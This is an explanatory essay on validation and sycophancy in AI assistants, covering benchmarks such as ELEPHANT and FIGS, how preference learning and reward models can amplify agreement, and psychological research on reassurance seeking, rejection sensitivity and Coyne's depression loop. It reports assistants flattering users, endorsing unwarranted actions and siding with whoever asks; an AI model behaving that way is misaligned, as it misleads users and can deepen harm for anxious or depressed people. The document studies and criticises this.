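# How People Differ in Wanting Validation, and What Preference Learning Should Do About It

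## What validation is and how preference learning picks it up

Validation means conveying to someone that their feelings, views or actions are understandable or right. People differ in how much of it they want, including from AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these assistants partly by preference learning, in which people choose between pairs of replies and training makes replies like the chosen ones more likely. If people tend to choose validating replies, the assistant can learn to validate more. Developers must then decide what to do when people want different amounts of validation, and when the validation people choose may not be good for them.

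This obviously matters in personal advice, which is a common use of AI. In a survey that Cheng (2025) cites, nearly half of the respondents under 30 said they had used AI for relationship advice. Suppose a user writes: "My sister made a joke about my divorce at Dad's birthday dinner. We had a huge row and I've blocked her everywhere. It's been three weeks and I still feel sick about it. Was I right to cut her off?" Here are three possible replies.

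| Reply | Wording | Acknowledges the feeling | Endorses the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsing | "You did the right thing. She humiliated you, and you don't owe her another chance." | Barely | Yes |
| Warm-candid | "That sounds humiliating, and of course you're still upset. I don't think one cruel joke is reason enough to cut her off, though. I'd call her." | Yes | No |
| Blunt | "No. One joke isn't a reason to cut off your sister. Call her." | No | No |

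The warm-candid and blunt replies give the same verdict and advice, but the warm-candid reply also acknowledges a feeling. This is a form of validation that doesn't commit the speaker to a view on whether blocking the sister was right. Almost anyone would be upset three weeks after a family row, including someone who had caused it. The endorsing reply instead gives endorsement, which is agreement that a claim is true or an action is right. Endorsement can be mistaken in a way that "of course you're upset" mostly can't.

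Praise and reassurance are different again. Praise assesses the person or their work favorably ("it took real strength to set that boundary"). Praise beyond what the person has earned is flattery. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes flattery from outright deception, because a flatterer can make only accurate statements and leave out the faults. Reassurance answers a fear, such as a worry about one's worth or about being loved ("You're not a bad person, and she still loves you"). The speaker often has no way of knowing whether the reassurance is true, and a chatbot that has read one paragraph about the sister certainly doesn't.

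### Sycophancy is unwarranted agreement

In AI, sycophancy is validation or agreement that the facts or the situation do not warrant, though researchers have not settled on this definition. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found the term applied to behaviors as different as giving in on a factual question, praising the user's intelligence and softening criticism. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors. About 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed little on which behaviors are sycophantic (single-rater reliability was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some experiments use the word for affirmation in general. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives the usual definition, unwarranted agreement, but operationalizes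 sycophancy as active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the results then concern affirmation whether or not it is warranted.

The word "warranted" matters because users are sometimes right. Suppose the user with the sister adds that the sister has been taking money from their father's account for a year, and pastes in the bank statements. A model that then moves towards the user's side is responding to evidence, while one that moves after "I really need you to back me up here" is responding to pressure. A benchmark that counts every change of position as failure would fail both models and give a perfect score to a model that contradicts everybody.

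*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, includes this distinction in its scoring rules. One rule requires the model to hold a supported position against insistence, distress or claims of status. Another requires it to revise that position when new facts come in, so refusing to concede to a user with good evidence breaks the rule. The benchmark scores acknowledgment of feelings on a separate axis, where a reply can fail by ignoring what the user shared, overriding the user's choices, or inventing an experience the user never described, such as calling a frustrated person "traumatized". Pulipaka and colleagues worry that under a single-axis measure, developers who train against any sign of warmth may end up with models that stick to the facts but come across as cold or dismissive. They call this the paternalism trap, and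 the blunt reply is a mild case of it.

### What people perceive, and what benchmarks count

How do sycophantic chatbots look to people? Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 participants across three studies read conversations between a person and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behavior. In the second and third studies the chatbot had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. The ratings sorted into three facets, which eight items now measure:

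- Uncritical agreement: the chatbot supported the person's viewpoint, did not disagree, and did not question assumptions.
- Obsequiousness: it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please, and put getting into the person's good graces first.
- Excitement: it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation and excited to engage.

The facets correlated differently with participants' other impressions of the chatbot. Participants who saw more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies), while those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust, but participants who saw more of it also saw more empathy (0.34 in both studies). So people seem to dislike fawning, at least when it is aimed at someone else, and to take agreement for understanding. These are correlations among readers' impressions, and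 people talking to the chatbot themselves might react differently.

The agreement items measure only whether the chatbot agreed, disagreed or questioned, so a chatbot that correctly agreed with a user would score high on that facet. The scale measures well how a chatbot comes across, but identifying sycophancy in the sense above from a high score also requires a separate judgment about the facts.

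*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most widely used benchmark for personal advice, has a related difficulty. It starts from Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others, and defines social sycophancy as preserving the user's face to excess. It measures four dimensions. Validation, in the paper's narrower sense, is affirming the user's emotions and perspective. Indirectness is hedging where clear guidance is called for ("only you can know what's right for your family"). Framing is accepting a premise that deserves a challenge, such as that the sister meant to humiliate. Moral sycophancy is siding with whoever is asking. To test for it, the researchers have a model retell a conflict from the other party's point of view and check whether the assistant clears both parties of blame.

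Across 11 models and some 3,000 open-ended advice questions, the assistants validated the user's feelings or perspective in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human advice-givers. They were indirect in 84% of replies (humans 21%) and accepted the user's framing in 88% (humans 60%). On the paired conflicts, they cleared both sides 48% of the time. Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran the same tests on newer ones and found that consumer apps mostly gave more sycophantic replies than the programming interfaces researchers normally use. DeepSeek was an exception, with moral sycophancy at 43% in the app and 82% through the programming interface.

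Cheng and colleagues note that validating feelings, being indirect and accepting the user's framing are fine in some contexts. The moral test is the least ambiguous of the four, since a model that tells both people in the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong is inconsistent under any moral standard. The validation score is the most ambiguous. Under its rubric, the warm-candid reply would probably count as sycophantic and the blunt one would not, although both give the same verdict.

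In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. They took comments from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum that told a poster they were in the wrong, and had a model rewrite them to engage more with the poster's perspective while keeping the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 98% of cases, but their scores for social sycophancy (three of the ELEPHANT dimensions plus a measure of positivity) rose substantially. When 200 participants compared originals with rewrites, they rated the warmer versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The preference held among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. For model-written comments, which were already fairly warm, the gain was only 0.13 points. This is fairly direct evidence that much of people's preference for warm replies doesn't depend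 on the reply taking the user's side, though the participants were judging replies to other people's problems.

Warmth and agreement still tend to occur together in models. Isley and colleagues measured deference by testing whether a model blames the user less when the user tells the story than when a neutral narrator does. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Instructing Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its own judgment first and then reworded it, the score was 0.48. So a reply can be both warm and candid, but a developer who simply asks for warmth will also get some endorsement.

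### From a choice between two replies to a trained assistant

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then train it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference learning usually comes next. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Preference learning begins with a prompt, such as the message about the sister, and two candidate replies. A human rater picks the better reply without having to explain the choice or say how strongly they feel about it. This is much of the method's appeal, since people find it far easier to recognize a good reply than to write rules for one. After collecting many such choices on many prompts, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts what raters would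 pick.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, it assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose (the number is invented) that 70 of 100 raters prefer the endorsing reply to the warm-candid one. The best-fitting gap is then the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points in favor of endorsing. The reward model will also apply whatever it has learned about such replies to messages that no rater saw.

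Last, the developer trains the assistant against the score. The assistant generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. In the idealized case the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β sets how hard the training pushes. Take an assistant that starts out giving the endorsing and warm-candid replies equally often and has no others. With β at 1 it ends up endorsing 70% of the time, the same share as the raters. With β at 3 it endorses about 93% of the time. A moderate lean among raters has become something close to a fixed habit. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the comparisons directly, a method whose name is direct preference optimization.)

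Real preference data lean slightly this way. When Cheng and colleagues scored replies to advice questions in three public preference datasets, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or perspective, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% of the preferred replies were indirect, compared with 54% of the rejected ones. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ in how often they accepted the user's framing. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidate replies then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. They also conjecture, but have not tested,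 that the lean is stronger when the person who wrote the message chooses the preferred reply; an outside rater has less reason to want the sister to be in the wrong.

Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 89% think preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy. The best evidence against this view comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models after each stage of training. OLMo 3's sycophancy on the ELEPHANT measures rose from 53% before any fine-tuning to 84% after supervised fine-tuning and 88% after preference training. Preference training slightly reduced sycophancy in the other two models. It raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

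These findings conflict less than they seem to. If rewards favor agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the others, the net effect over a whole benchmark could easily be small or negative. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues also implies that a model which already agrees nearly every time can't come to agree much more. But the results from Yang and colleagues do weaken the claim that users' tastes explain everything, because developers choose the example conversations. Their three models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and none went through the full reward-model procedure at the preference stage, so it is unclear how far the result applies to the big commercial assistants.

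### When raters disagree

In the invented example, 30 raters out of 100 wanted the warm-candid reply. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent them as people with a different preference. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the standard method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared standard. A 70–30 split could mean that every rater was somewhat torn and would choose differently on another day, or that 70 people reliably want someone on their side and 30 reliably don't. The model fits the same 0.85-point gap in both cases. Some developers go further and reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training, which discards the 30 raters' choices entirely. Where the disagreement is real, fitting one score amounts to holding an election, and in the idealized case it ranks replies the same way as the Borda count, an old voting rule.

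A developer can choose among three broad policies for handling these differences. Aggregating means learning one standard from everyone's choices and applying it to every user. Personalizing means learning a standard for each user, so that someone who keeps picking endorsing replies gets more of them. Overriding means training against some of what users choose, for instance by penalizing endorsement that the facts don't support, even when raters like it.

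Which of these replies is best depends on whether the developer wants to improve momentary mood, satisfaction with the reply, or longer-run wellbeing, which are easy to confuse. The endorsing reply may well make the user feel better for the evening. Satisfaction can differ from mood, since a person can feel worse after reading the warm-candid reply and still think it the more useful of the two. Longer-run wellbeing here includes whether the sisters' children still see each other at Christmas and whether the user can get through the next quarrel without asking a chatbot who was right. A rater's choice between two replies is closest to a measure of satisfaction, and often a bystander's satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues join earlier calls to train for long-term benefit instead of immediate preference. That would take a different kind of data, because a rater choosing between the three replies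 can't know whether the user ever called.

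## Reassurance seeking, rejection sensitivity and attachment anxiety

Some of the 70 raters who chose the endorsing reply in the invented example may simply have thought the user was right. Others may have chosen it because they would badly want to hear it themselves. Psychologists were studying people with this strong wish long before chatbots existed, mostly in couples, students and psychiatric patients. Much of their work concerns three traits. Excessive reassurance seeking is repeatedly asking others whether one is loved, worthy or safe, even after they have said yes. Rejection sensitivity is a tendency to expect rejection anxiously, perceive it readily and react to it strongly. Attachment anxiety is a persistent fear of abandonment in close relationships, with a strong need for closeness.

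Suppose the user with the sister texts their brother, who doesn't reply. Someone high in rejection sensitivity may conclude that the brother has taken the sister's side. Someone high in attachment anxiety may worry that their own partner will leave too. An excessive reassurance seeker asks the partner, "You don't think I'm a terrible person, do you?", hears "Of course not", and asks again at bedtime. One person can easily have all three traits, but they don't always occur together. For example, a rejection-sensitive person may be so sure of being refused that they never ask anybody for anything.

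### How psychologists measure the traits

Researchers usually measure excessive reassurance seeking with four questions, answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust* (Evraire, Dozois and Wilde, 2022) gives two of them. One is whether respondents often ask the people close to them how those people truly feel about them, and the other is whether those people sometimes get fed up with this. The remaining two are so similar that *Understanding Dysregulated Behaviors and Compulsions* used only one of each kind. Half of the score therefore reflects how other people react. Someone who asks constantly but whose family never minds would average only 4 out of 7, and only respondents who say that others get fed up with them can get the top score. The questions also cover only reassurance about whether others care.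 *Excessive reassurance seeking and anxiety pathology* (2012) introduced a separate measure for reassurance about general threats and about being judged.

Downey and Feldman (1996), in *Implications of Rejection Sensitivity for Intimate Relationships*, measured rejection sensitivity by having students imagine making 18 requests of parents, friends, partners, teachers and near-strangers. The requests range from borrowing a classmate's notes to "You ask your boyfriend/girlfriend if he/she really loves you". For each one, people rate from 1 to 6 how concerned or anxious they would be about the answer, and from 1 to 6 how likely the other person would be to say yes. The score for one situation is

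concern × (7 − expected acceptance)

Subtracting from 7 turns expected acceptance into expected rejection. The total is the average over the 18 situations, so it can run from 1 to 36. Here is how three imaginary students might answer "You ask your parents to come to an occasion important to you":

| Student | Concern | Expected acceptance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxious, expects a no | 5 | 2 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
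| Anxious, expects a yes | 5 | 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Unconcerned, expects a no | 1 | 2 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

A high rejection sensitivity score requires both anxiety about rejection and an expectation of it. Downey and Feldman multiplied the two because one often appeared without the other in their pilot interviews. For example, some students were nervous about inviting their parents but had no doubt their parents would come. The 584 students in the first full sample averaged 9.66, and the highest score was 23.5. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.78 between tests four months apart.

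The questionnaire covers only the expectation of rejection. To test whether people who expect rejection also perceive it more readily, Downey and Feldman had 47 of the students chat for ten minutes with a friendly stranger who was secretly working with the researchers. The experimenter then told about half of them that the stranger did not want to continue, without saying why, and told the rest that there was no time for a second conversation. Students with higher rejection sensitivity felt more rejected when they heard that the stranger did not want to continue, but not when they heard that time had run out. The effect did not extend to anxiety, anger or depression, so the sensitive students weren't simply more upset by everything. One of them worried "that I had bored him", while a less sensitive student thought the stranger might have been in a rush.

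The idea of attachment anxiety comes from research on how infants bond with their caregivers. In Evraire and colleagues' account, a child whose caregiver responds inconsistently doesn't learn to calm down alone and keeps looking to other people for comfort. Adults high in attachment anxiety tend to think poorly of themselves and well of others, which makes other people's opinions seem worth having. The usual questionnaire asks people to rate 36 statements about close relationships from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly). Some statements measure anxiety, for instance about losing a partner's love, and the rest measure avoidance, or discomfort with closeness. People get a separate average score for each. Avoidant people typically handle distress by keeping their distance.

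Rejection sensitivity overlaps only weakly with these attachment styles. In the larger of the samples in which Downey and Feldman compared them, it correlated at 0.24 with anxious attachment and 0.17 with avoidant attachment. Reassurance seeking is more clearly linked to anxious attachment. Evraire and colleagues had 110 couples keep daily records for two weeks, and found that anxiously attached people sought more reassurance and avoidant people sought less. Shaver, Schachner and Mikulincer (2005), in *Attachment style, excessive reassurance seeking, relationship processes, and depression*, regard reassurance seeking as one facet of attachment anxiety. In their two samples, of 72 and 61 couples, people who sought more reassurance were more depressed, but only because they were also more anxiously attached. If that is right, reassurance seeking is mainly a sign of attachment anxiety and may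 do little harm by itself.

### Reassurance and ordinary support

Everyone seeks reassurance sometimes, and whether it helps can depend on who is asking. Evraire and colleagues describe an earlier diary study in which women low in attachment anxiety were in a better mood the day after seeking reassurance, while women high in attachment anxiety were in a worse mood. In their own data, anxiously attached women trusted their partners less the day after seeking reassurance. When avoidant men sought it, their partners trusted them more the next day, possibly because the partners welcomed a request for closeness from an avoidant man.

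Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, distinguish reassurance from support by what the person wants. People seeking support want encouragement or help coping with distress, while people who seek reassurance excessively want to feel certain they are safe from harm, and turn to someone who seems to have the information that would settle the matter. For example, "I feel awful, can you stay on the phone for a bit?" is a request for support, and "Are you sure I'm not a bad person?" is a request for reassurance. A listener can give support without taking a position on what the person fears, as the warm-candid reply does in its first sentence.

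Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed 20 patients who sought reassurance excessively. Ten had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat actions that relieve the anxiety. The other ten had health anxiety, a persistent fear of being seriously ill. The patients with OCD said they sought support only occasionally, when they felt low, and people gave it happily. They listened much more carefully when they wanted reassurance than when they wanted support, and some studied the other person's face to judge whether that person was telling the truth.

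The distinction between support and reassurance isn't obvious to everyone who might benefit from it. Seven of the ten patients with health anxiety couldn't think of a time when they had sought support for their fears, even after the interviewer explained the term. Five of them regarded reassurance as a form of support. So a developer may not learn much by asking users whether they want support or reassurance.

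### Coyne's loop

Why would people keep asking a question when they have already had the answer? The best-known explanation comes from Coyne's *Toward an Interactional Description of Depression* (1976, reprinted in 1985). Most earlier writers had described depressed people as closed off and unable to take in the support around them. Coyne argued that the support itself often becomes unconvincing, through a process that goes roughly like this:

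1. A person loses something that mattered to them, such as a relationship or a job, and their mood drops.
2. They look for signs that they still matter to the people they have left. They may ask directly, or they may complain, withdraw or say that everything is hopeless.
3. The people around them respond with reassurance. Any relief is short, because the person can't tell whether the others believe what they are saying or are saying it only because they felt they had to.
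4. Time would settle the question, but the person can't bear to wait, so they ask again.
5. The others become tired and irritated. The person's obvious suffering makes them feel too guilty to show it, so they go on saying kind things in a voice that sounds less and less kind.
6. The person notices the mismatch and takes it as confirmation. Their mood gets worse and they ask more. Some of the others start to keep away, and by now the rejection is real.

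The fifth step matters most to Coyne's argument. In Coyne's account, a depressed person who insists that everyone is secretly sick of them is partly right, even if they seem to outsiders to be distorting reality. They can't correct the parts they have wrong because nobody will tell them the truth. Honest attempts to break the loop also tend to fail, because "What do you really think of me?" sounds like another request for comfort, and a sincere answer sounds like all the insincere ones. Coyne uses the loop to explain how a low mood that has already begun can deepen, and doesn't deny that biology or a person's history also matter.

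Patience doesn't necessarily reassure people. Coyne describes a husband who uses his symptoms to test whether his wife accepts him. If she puts up with everything, he may conclude only that she can't leave. If she nearly leaves and then comes back, she seems to be staying by choice, until she again seems too tolerant and his doubts return. Stronger reassurance can fail too. A student therapist responded to a client's complaints of worthlessness by telling the client, over several weeks, that she loved her. The client eventually suggested that if this was true, they should spend the night together. The therapist panicked and ended the treatment.

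Coyne based most of this on clinical reports, but he had early results from two studies of his own. In the questionnaire study, people were less likely to respond with open hostility to a depressed person, even one who was hostile to them. In the other, people talked on the phone for 20 minutes with a depressed outpatient, a non-depressed outpatient, or someone who was not a patient. Those who had talked to depressed patients were more depressed, anxious and hostile themselves afterward, and less willing to talk again. They mostly hid this during the call, and offered unrealistic reassurance and useless advice. Both results fit the fifth step well, although neither a questionnaire nor a single call with a stranger can show how a marriage changes over months.

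### How well the evidence supports the loop

Later researchers isolated reassurance seeking from Coyne's rather complicated account and tested it as a trait. *Excessive Reassurance Seeking* (Joiner and Metalsky, 2001) reports six studies. The first two checked that the trait is coherent and distinct from related ones. In the third, among people with psychiatric diagnoses, high reassurance seeking was specific to depression, while other interpersonal traits were not. The fourth is particularly useful because it followed people who had no depressive symptoms at the start, so existing depression can't easily explain its result. Those who later developed symptoms had already scored higher on reassurance seeking, but not on the other interpersonal measures. In the last two, people who sought more reassurance reacted to later stress with more depressive symptoms.

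The correlation between reassurance seeking and depression is well established. Starr and Davila (2008), in *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection*, combined 38 studies with 6,973 participants and found an average correlation of 0.32 when both were measured at the same time. A 2020 meta-analysis by Wakeling, Stukas and colleagues, which covered 102 studies of reassurance seeking and the related habit of seeking negative feedback, estimated the same correlation at 0.33. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.32 means that about 60% of people who seek more reassurance than average are also more depressed than average, compared with 50% by chance. How much reassurance a particular person seeks is therefore a poor guide to how depressed they are.

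The link with rejection is much weaker. Across 16 studies, Starr and Davila found a correlation of 0.14, which by the same calculation means 54% instead of 50%. This is a problem for Coyne's theory, which holds that reassurance seeking contributes to depression by provoking rejection. The correlation could be low because rejection takes a long time to build up and most studies measure it only once. But it was also lower when other people reported the rejection than when the reassurance seekers did, so people who fear rejection may perceive some that isn't there.

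Such correlations can't show what causes what. Depressed people may ask for more reassurance because they are depressed, or attachment anxiety may produce both the asking and the depression, as Shaver and colleagues think. People in a low mood may also give gloomier answers about everything, including how often they ask and how tired others are of it. Interviews gave weaker correlations with depression than questionnaires did, which would fit this. The two questions about other people's irritation also put a little rejection into the measure of reassurance seeking. Comparing different people at one moment doesn't show what happens when one person starts to ask more. Evraire and colleagues also point out that over two-thirds of the studies used people of college age, whose relationships may be less settled than most.

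A few studies avoid some of these problems. Stewart and Harkness (2015), in *The Interpersonal Toxicity of Excessive Reassurance-Seeking*, followed 118 women and their romantic partners for a year and recorded who ended the relationship. Partners left sooner when the women had sought more reassurance at the start of the study, whether or not the women had depressive symptoms. Reassurance seeking did not predict break-ups in general, which suggests that it wasn't just a marker of bad relationships. A break-up is an event with a date, so it is better evidence of rejection than a questionnaire, but something else about these women or their relationships could still have led their partners to leave.

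The most direct test is an experiment in *Do you really love me?*, an undergraduate thesis (Cannon, 2012). Cannon led some members of student couples to believe that their partner was seeking reassurance from them. They felt more frustrated and less close to the partner, but mainly when the partner really was in a low mood. This supports Coyne's original theory that depression and repeated asking together drive people away, whereas Stewart and Harkness found that asking alone was enough. Both findings can be right, because feeling briefly frustrated in a laboratory is very different from leaving a partner, and the women in the year-long study had far more time to exhaust their partners' patience.

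*Vulnerability to depressive symptoms* (Haeffel, Voelz and Joiner, 2007) examined the last step in Coyne's theory, from rejection to deeper depression, by assessing 111 students twice, five weeks apart. Students who sought a lot of reassurance became more depressed only if they also became less satisfied with the support they were getting. A loss of support didn't predict a change in depression without high reassurance seeking. The pattern didn't appear for anxiety. This is what Coyne's theory predicts, but the students reported their support and their mood in the same two sessions, and becoming depressed might have made them less satisfied with their friends.

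Rejection sensitivity is also linked to poorer mental health. *Associations between rejection sensitivity and mental health outcomes* (Gao, Assink and colleagues) combined 72 studies and found average correlations of about 0.34 with depression, 0.41 with anxiety and 0.38 with loneliness, with similar figures in clinical and community samples. Here too, causation may run both ways. *Long-Term Associations of Justice Sensitivity, Rejection Sensitivity, and Depressive Symptoms* (Bondü, Sahyazici-Knaak and Esser, 2017) followed 1,665 German children and young people over one to two years and found that rejection sensitivity predicted later depressive symptoms, and vice versa.

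Coyne thought that the depressed person's suspicions were largely accurate, while according to the theory of rejection sensitivity, some people see rejection that isn't there. Downey and Feldman's study of 80 dating couples partly supports both views. Rejection-sensitive people were more likely to think that their partner wanted to leave, and this was just as true after controlling for the partner's actual commitment. But their partners also reported being less satisfied with the relationship. The sensitive people's behavior seems to be part of the reason, so a mistaken fear of rejection can apparently help cause some rejection. Their partners described the men as more jealous and the women as more hostile and less supportive. Jealousy accounted for about 29% of the link between men's rejection sensitivity and their partners' dissatisfaction.

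### Why clinicians try to reduce reassurance

Clinicians usually see reassurance as a problem in OCD even when nobody tires of giving it. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) explains that they regard seeking it as similar to compulsions such as checking the door or washing one's hands. A person has a frightening thought, such as that the house will burn down. Someone tells them that the stove is off, and the fear subsides. But the person credits the reassurance for their safety and never finds out that the house would have been fine without it, so they need to ask again the next time the thought comes.

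Reassurance in OCD also moves responsibility to somebody else. One woman Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed would call someone into the bathroom on the pretext that the tap was "doing something really weird". Once that person had looked at the tap and found nothing wrong, they were the last to have seen it, so a flood would not be her fault. All ten patients with OCD said reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. The effect soon wore off in both groups. One patient described immediate relief and then "getting grabbed in the guts again". Another would think of a question she should have asked as soon as she left the doctor's office.

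Therapists therefore commonly tell patients to stop asking for reassurance and their families to stop giving it. *What do you really need?* (Neal and Radomsky, 2019) discusses this technique, which clinicians call reducing accommodation. It can be very hard on people. Every patient in Halldorsson and Salkovskis's study became more fearful when reassurance was unavailable, and those with OCD often also felt angry or abandoned. Most patients kept asking until they got an answer, or went to someone else. Halldorsson and Salkovskis compare simply withholding reassurance to turning off the water on someone who washes compulsively. *Fighting OCD together* (Causier and Salkovskis) also says that patients do not tolerate it well.

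The alternative is to comfort the person without answering the question. A partner might say, "I can see this is really frightening, and I'll sit with you, but I'm not going to tell you whether the stove is off." Neal and Radomsky (2019), in *How Do I Say This?*, suggest that patients may find this kind of support more helpful and less upsetting than a plain refusal. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is still limited. The Health Research Authority's *A comparison of treatments for reassurance-seeking* describes a British case series set up to compare treatment with and without added emotional support.

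Studies of broader treatments offer some indirect evidence. *Family and Couple Integrated Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Adults with OCD*, a meta-analysis of 15 studies, concludes that involving the family improves patients' symptoms. But most such programs teach relatives to help with exposure exercises, in which the patient faces the feared situation without performing the usual ritual, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from giving less reassurance.

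The trial that comes closest to isolating this involved people with depressive symptoms, not OCD. *Excessive reassurance-seeking, interpersonal rejection, rejection sensitivity and depressive symptoms* tested Coyne's theory and a newer one, similar to the OCD account, which holds that asking for reassurance briefly calms a person's fear of rejection but strengthens it in the long run. Of the 83 people randomly assigned to three groups, 33 tried to reduce their reassurance seeking and talked about their rejection sensitivity, 34 wrote about their rejection sensitivity but weren't told to seek less reassurance, and 16 waited for treatment.

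Depressive symptoms fell significantly in both treatment groups compared with the waiting list. The writing group reduced their reassurance seeking about as much as the group trying to ask less, and the two groups did not differ afterwards in average depressive symptoms or quality of life, though a larger share of the group trying to ask less reached a clinically significant improvement. In both groups, the fall in reassurance seeking statistically accounted for at least some of the fall in depression. This gives some support to the idea that asking less is good for people, but people may also ask less because they feel better. The trial gives little reason to think that telling someone to stop asking works better than helping them think about why they ask.

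### When the listener never tires

None of these studies involved a chatbot, so what follows is inference. An AI assistant can answer "Are you sure?" repeatedly, at any hour, without becoming impatient or leaving. The second half of Coyne's loop, in which the partner tires and rejects the person, should therefore mostly disappear between user and assistant. For some people this could be a substantial benefit. The students whom Haeffel and colleagues followed became more depressed only when their support seemed to be getting worse. Coyne thought that people resist depression better when they have support that their symptoms can't threaten, and a chatbot offers something like that. It might also relieve some of the strain on a partner who has heard the question too often.

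The first half of the loop only requires a person to doubt the answer, and an assistant gives them good reason to. Coyne's depressed person wonders whether others are kind because they mean it or because they felt pressed to be. If preference learning has trained an assistant to give the replies people like to hear, users who suspect it would have said something nice anyway are fairly accurate. The assistant is also in the position of the wife who can't leave. Users can't learn from its patience whether they are easy to live with, because it would be just as patient with anybody.

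When a chatbot replaces a partner who gets tired of giving reassurance, the person also loses a limit on seeking it. Haciomeroglu cites research in which people stopped seeking reassurance because they worried about embarrassment or about annoying the other person. Coyne's list of protections against depression includes having someone who will say directly, and without punishing the person, that their behavior has become hard to understand or put up with. A chatbot that answers every time doesn't cause that embarrassment, and it won't give that kind of honest feedback unless its developers train it to.

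The likely harm therefore depends on why someone seeks reassurance. A mildly depressed person whose main danger is driving friends away may well be safer asking a chatbot than exhausted friends, provided that they keep seeing those friends. For someone with OCD, the relief itself maintains the problem, so unlimited reassurance could make it worse. The standard questionnaire would be bad at detecting this because half of its questions are about whether other people have become irritated. Someone who takes all their worries to a chatbot could ask for reassurance a hundred times a day and still get a middling score.

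## Why people can enjoy praise they do not believe

People can enjoy praise they doubt, just as they can enjoy reassurance they doubt. Suppose the user with the sister privately thinks of themselves as a difficult person who overreacts and wears people out. The assistant replies, "You're obviously a patient and fair-minded person." The user may feel better for a minute, decide that the assistant is wrong, and take its next compliment less seriously. Psychologists have two main theories about whether someone like this wants the praise, and the evidence suggests that the answer depends a lot on how one asks.

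### Two theories of what people want to hear

Self-enhancement theory holds that everyone wants to think well of themselves and therefore prefers favorable feedback. Consistent with this, people tend to take credit for their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and expect their future to be better than the average person's.

According to self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann proposed in 1983, people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is negative. A stable view of themselves helps people predict how others will treat them and decide how to act. People who think they are disorganized but hear that they are very organized must doubt either the speaker or their own self-knowledge. They may also worry that the speaker will expect too much of them.

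Self-enhancement and self-verification theories both predict that people who like themselves will prefer praise. This makes many studies of praise hard to interpret, since Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, estimate that roughly 70% of people in an unselected sample have positive self-views. The theories disagree about people with low self-esteem, who should want praise as much as anyone else if self-enhancement is the stronger motive, but should prefer criticism that matches their self-view if self-verification is stronger. Researchers usually test a weaker prediction, that people with negative self-views prefer praise less strongly than other people do. A result can therefore support self-verification even if everyone in the study preferred praise.

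Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, found that the same people wanted to hear good things about themselves and wanted feedback that matched their own view of themselves. They told female students that a computer had analyzed their personalities, and let them choose which parts of the analysis to see. The main results come from 20 women who thought they were clearly good at one of five things, such as sports or social skills, and clearly bad at another. Half of them most wanted to hear about their best attribute, and only one most wanted to hear about her worst. For each attribute, the women also picked two questions from a list of six, three inviting praise and three inviting criticism. They mostly picked questions inviting praise for their best attribute (1.3 of the two on average) and questions inviting criticism for their worst (1.25 of the two).

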